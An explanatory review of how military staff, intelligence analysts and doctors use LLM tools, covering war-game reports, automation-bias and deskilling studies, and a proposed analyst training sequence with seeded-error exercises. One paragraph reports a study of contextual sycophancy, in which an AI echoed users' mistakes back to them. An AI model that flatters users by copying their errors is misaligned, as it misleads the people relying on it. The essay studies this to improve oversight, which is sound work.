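The US Marine Corps Command and Staff College held five planning exercises in 2024–2025, and in four of them a small number of students could use an LLM tool. *Human-Machine Planning* (Chapa and Cantu, 2025), written by a faculty member and a graduate, draws on student surveys and the vendor's usage data. Students used the tool most at the start, when they were analysing the mission and wanted many ideas, and less later on. Those who kept using it rated its answers more highly, but they may have been the keener or more skilled users.

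Officers also used the tool mainly for work outside their own specialism. An artillery officer was much more eager to use it when the exercise made him a logistics or information planner. In the final exercise, where more students worked in their own field, they often found its answers redundant. Using the tool this way is sensible for finding basic knowledge, but it makes errors harder to catch because people relied on the model where they were least able to tell that it was wrong.

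Many students became frustrated when they couldn't get useful results from the AI, and groups often preferred to ask each other. Chapa and Cantu recommend coaching, ready-made prompts and fixed points at which a team must consult the AI. Their observations support the coaching, but in recommending compulsory checkpoints they assume that the AI improves plans, which the exercises didn't measure. Officers who settle a question by arguing with colleagues may also be doing what a staff is supposed to do.

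The US Army War College's experiments used Donovan, another Scale AI product. *Responsibly Pursuing Generative Artificial Intelligence (GenAI) for the War Fighter* (Wilcox and Pfaff, 2025) reports that in a week-long secret-level war game in May 2025, Donovan guessed movement times instead of calculating them, reasoned poorly about geography and had trouble remembering earlier work. The contract that paid for the licences didn't cover fixing these faults.

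*AI Command and Staff* (Wilcox and Metcalf, 2026) describes a July 2026 exercise in which staff officers played a game set in the Pacific. The organisers discouraged one team from using Donovan, an AI tool, at first, and the team asked it for a solution as soon as the rules allowed. Its plan looked sound but ignored limits on resources. The players noticed after thirty minutes, yet one still deferred to it, saying, "The machine said it was okay." They nearly lost the game because of the delay. Making people think before they consult an AI evidently doesn't protect them if they haven't formed their own view by then.

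In the other exercise, student strategists proposed American responses to a Chinese cyber-attack. Neither they nor Donovan mentioned Taiwan, which the instructor thought important. Wilcox and Metcalf conclude that generative AI can't reason abductively. The exercise can't show that, because the students also missed Taiwan, and their omission doesn't mean that people can't reason abductively. Pfaff, their colleague, thinks AI is particularly valuable for supporting this kind of reasoning.

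Wilcox and Metcalf call their evidence anecdotal. Donovan ran on GPT-4o, and many newer systems can do calculations with separate software, so its trouble with movement times is a poor guide to current tools. The officer's deference is more likely to recur because it doesn't depend on the model.

An Air Force experiment had a better outcome. Breaking Defense reported that, in the service's initial analysis, digital aids helped people produce three times as many valid solutions to problems such as striking a target or refuelling aircraft. The colonel in charge said the machine's errors were "on par with human error". An expert can check answers to such problems fairly quickly, which may explain much of the difference.

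### Ellison's two kinds of output

AI literacy means knowing enough about how AI systems work and fail to question their output. It doesn't require analysts to build or operate the systems, argues Ellison (2026), in *All-Source Intelligence Analysts as Confident Consumers of AI-Enabled Outputs*. Analysts need to be able to answer three sets of questions about a tool:

- Which questions can it address, and does the decision-maker need those answered?
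- What data did its developers train it on, and how similar is the present case?
- What does the output represent (a description, an estimate, a classification or a cause), and what are its limits?

Ellison then separates two kinds of output. An *AI-facilitated* output comes from work the analysts could have done themselves, given time, such as counting the vehicles at Dresk. An *AI-generated* output comes from patterns that people could not practically have found, such as a finding that Torvian rail traffic resembles traffic in the weeks before earlier invasions in ways that only show up across millions of records.

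A syllabus therefore needs only a short module on facilitated outputs, in which trainees learn to choose a tool and check a sample of its results against their own manual work. Generated outputs need most of the teaching time because there is no manual version to compare them with. Ellison wants every analyst to have this training as a baseline, and warns that some intelligence questions concern events unlike anything in past data.

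The distinction is useful, but LLM use often combines the two. A summary of 5,000 reports is facilitated work, since a person could have written it, yet it also affects what the analyst notices. Training for this use needs more than a short module. The second set of questions is also hard to answer for a commercial LLM, because developers seldom publish their training data. A trainee can instead test the model on old cases from the same region. Ellison reports no trial of the proposed training.

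### Whether AI literacy training improves error detection

*Generative AI Literacy Training Improves Intelligence Analysts' Discrimination* (2026) provides the most direct evidence, which concerns images. Intelligence analysts took a 30-minute course with 50 AI-generated images and seven real ones, and afterwards they were better at telling the two apart. Two groups saw the same test images in opposite order, so the improvement didn't come from an easier second test. Professional experience gave no measurable advantage. The images came from 2024 systems, and finding a flaw in a photograph is very different from noticing that a caveat is missing from a paragraph.

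Doctors have taken much longer courses and still followed bad advice. In a 2025 trial in Pakistan, 44 physicians with 20 hours of AI literacy training diagnosed six written cases, with optional advice from ChatGPT. Researchers put errors into the advice on three of the cases for half of the physicians. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports that this group scored an average of 14 percentage points lower than the other half, after statistical adjustment. If the errors had no effect on the other three cases, the loss on the affected ones was about 28 points. About 70% of the physicians consulted ChatGPT, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*.

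The trial had no untrained group, so it can't show whether the course helped, but it does show that 20 hours of training didn't make the physicians safe. Training can also be given too much credit. An earlier trial, registered by Akhtar (2025) in *Diagnostic Reasoning With and Without AI Support*, was designed to measure the benefit of ChatGPT, since every doctor was to take an AI literacy course and only some were to have the tool. KAUST's *Can AI Make Physicians Better at Diagnosis?* (2026), which announces a talk on this research, nonetheless attributes a gain of 27.5 points in that trial to the course.

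Training seems to change how people question AI more than how well they judge its answers. In *The Hidden Cost of Contextual Sycophancy*, Koyuturk, Guidotti and Ognibene (2026) had 60 people rank items for survival, alone and then with an AI, before and after a lesson on prompting. After the lesson, the AI copied fewer of their mistakes, but some still spread. *Teaching Students to Question the Machine* (2026) found that middle-school students who attended a short workshop asked more follow-up questions and did modestly better on a science task, though their scores remained low.

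### Loss of skill

Nobody seems to have published a measurement of skill loss among intelligence analysts who use AI. The evidence comes from other work:

| People studied | Result once they worked without AI | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| 19 experienced endoscopists in Poland | Share of examinations that found a precancerous growth was 22.4%, down from 28.4% before AI | The patients before and after differed |
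| 13 endoscopists in Norway | No significant change from before AI | Few doctors, some with under 30 examinations in the last phase |
| 52 novice software engineers | Weaker understanding, code reading and debugging | Novices only |
| Volunteers solving logic puzzles | Those who had asked for AI help did worse | Short, with a simulated AI |

*Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* sets out the objections to the Polish study, including that two secondary measures of detection didn't fall significantly. The Norwegian trial, *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026), covered 5,013 examinations. Its margin of error is wide enough that, despite an apparent contradiction with the Polish study, its results for experienced doctors are compatible with a fall in detection from about 28% to 23%, nearly as large as the Polish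 one. The two studies also counted different kinds of growth. Together they leave open whether using AI erodes doctors' skills.

The other two studies are about learning. *Brainrot* (2026) describes the engineers, who did worst when they used AI passively. Using AI did not save them significant time. In the puzzle experiment, *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026), later performance depended less on how often people asked for help than on how much reasoning they still did themselves. People who ask for help may also be weaker to begin with. According to *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026), an OECD review similarly found several studies in which AI improved people's work, but the advantage vanished or reversed when they lost access.

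Confidence can erode along with skill. *From Future of Work to Future of Workers* (2026) describes a physicist who always checks the AI but admits to self-doubt "even when I disagree". An analyst with the same self-doubt could find an error and still leave it in.

### A training sequence

The evidence suggests teaching in this order:

1. **Analysis without AI.** Trainees get the reports from an old crisis, with the names changed, and write a two-page assessment with a probability. They then defend it against a colleague who plays the adversary. War Room (2026) describes a student whose tidy written plan collapsed within minutes against a live opponent: "I thought I understood this problem when I wrote it. I didn't." The instructor keeps the scores as a baseline.
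2. **How models fail.** Trainees study real errors next to the sources that expose them. Then they try to cause some, for instance by asking what stands under the cloud at Dresk, or by putting one question in three wordings. Wilcox and Metcalf recommend breaking models in training for this reason. Ellison's three sets of questions belong here too.
3. **Supervised use with seeded errors.** Trainees work on another old case with an AI whose output the instructor has sometimes altered. They know that errors may occur but not where. In a school experiment, *How Children Design and Reason about Trustworthy AI Chatbots* (2026), software rewrote some replies so that they stayed fluent but became wrong, with nothing on the screen to give this away. An agency could do the same with lost caveats and omissions. Some drafts should contain no planted errors, or trainees will learn to reject everything.
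4. **Scored practice with feedback.** Trainees review drafts and make forecasts on questions that events will settle within weeks. After each draft, the instructor shows them the passage that exposed every error they missed. After each deadline, they see their Brier score.

The scoring in the last two stages has to penalise false alarms. Suppose a draft has 50 claims, of which 5 are wrong. One trainee marks 30 claims and catches all 5 errors. Another marks 6 and catches 4. A simple score subtracts the share of correct claims that the trainee wrongly marked from the share of errors caught:

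$$\frac{5}{5}-\frac{25}{45}\approx 0.44\qquad\qquad\frac{4}{5}-\frac{2}{45}\approx 0.76$$

The second trainee is the better reviewer, although the first caught more. Marking everything scores zero, as does marking nothing.

Nobody has tested the whole sequence. The image study cites an experiment by Geissler, Robertson and Feuerriegel in which examples and written explanations improved people's detection of fakes more than practice with feedback did. That is a reason to spend longer on the second stage. The fourth stage is still necessary because an agency can't otherwise tell who is ready to review alone, and because forecasters can't learn from examples whether the events they give a 30% chance happen about 30% of the time.

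The right length for this training is also unknown. Small Wars Journal (2026) reports that students at the US Army's staff college received two hours of training on prompting and overriding the AI before one war game. The physicians received ten times as much and still made serious mistakes. An agency could retest its trainees after six months, once without AI and once with a flawed draft, and lengthen any stage of the training whose effects have worn off.

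### How junior analysts can still gain expertise

Junior analysts used to learn by summarising reports, building timelines and drafting background paragraphs, the tasks an agency is most likely to give to AI. Experience matters for oversight. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was an AI. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of correct ratings fell from about 80% to 20% among inexperienced radiologists, and from 82% to 46% among very experienced ones.

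*AI as Teammate* (2026) points out that in medicine, the obvious remedy for a lost skill is to restore the practice that AI displaced. A junior analyst who started work after AI arrived has no earlier skill to restore, so the agency has to plan the practice from the beginning. It needs to keep only the old tasks that teach people to check the AI. Counting vehicles by hand for years teaches little, but an analyst who has never read raw intercepts won't know what an AI summary tends to leave out.

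One way is to have juniors write some papers entirely by hand. In the earlier example, the Torvian assessment took 240 minutes by hand and 80 with AI, including the checks. A junior who writes every fourth paper by hand spends an average of

$$\frac{240+3\times 80}{4}=120$$

minutes on each, so the agency keeps three quarters of the time saved. On the other three papers, the junior can make a first attempt before the AI helps, or ask it for a hint instead of a draft. Such limits may only prevent harm. *Designing Against Deskilling* (2026) notes that earlier research on assistants that withhold answers found they could prevent losses, but had not shown that people learned more than they would without AI.

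Juniors can also use the time saved for practice they never used to get. An analyst may wait months to learn whether a real judgement was right, and sometimes never finds out. With old cases, they can make a judgement in the morning and see the outcome in the afternoon. A senior colleague should review the reasoning as well as the result, because a good judgement can turn out wrong through bad luck. Juniors should also brief their own papers aloud and answer questions without the AI. If they can't explain why the paper uses the word "unlikely", they should go back to the reports and work without the AI until they can, which is close to what Wilcox and Metcalf advise planners to do.

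This training will be hard to defend near a deadline. When participants in *From Future of Work to Future of Workers* discussed protecting their skills, one replied, "Good luck selling that when we're 15% faster." Analysts will keep writing papers by hand only if managers schedule the work as training and don't count the extra 160 minutes against them.
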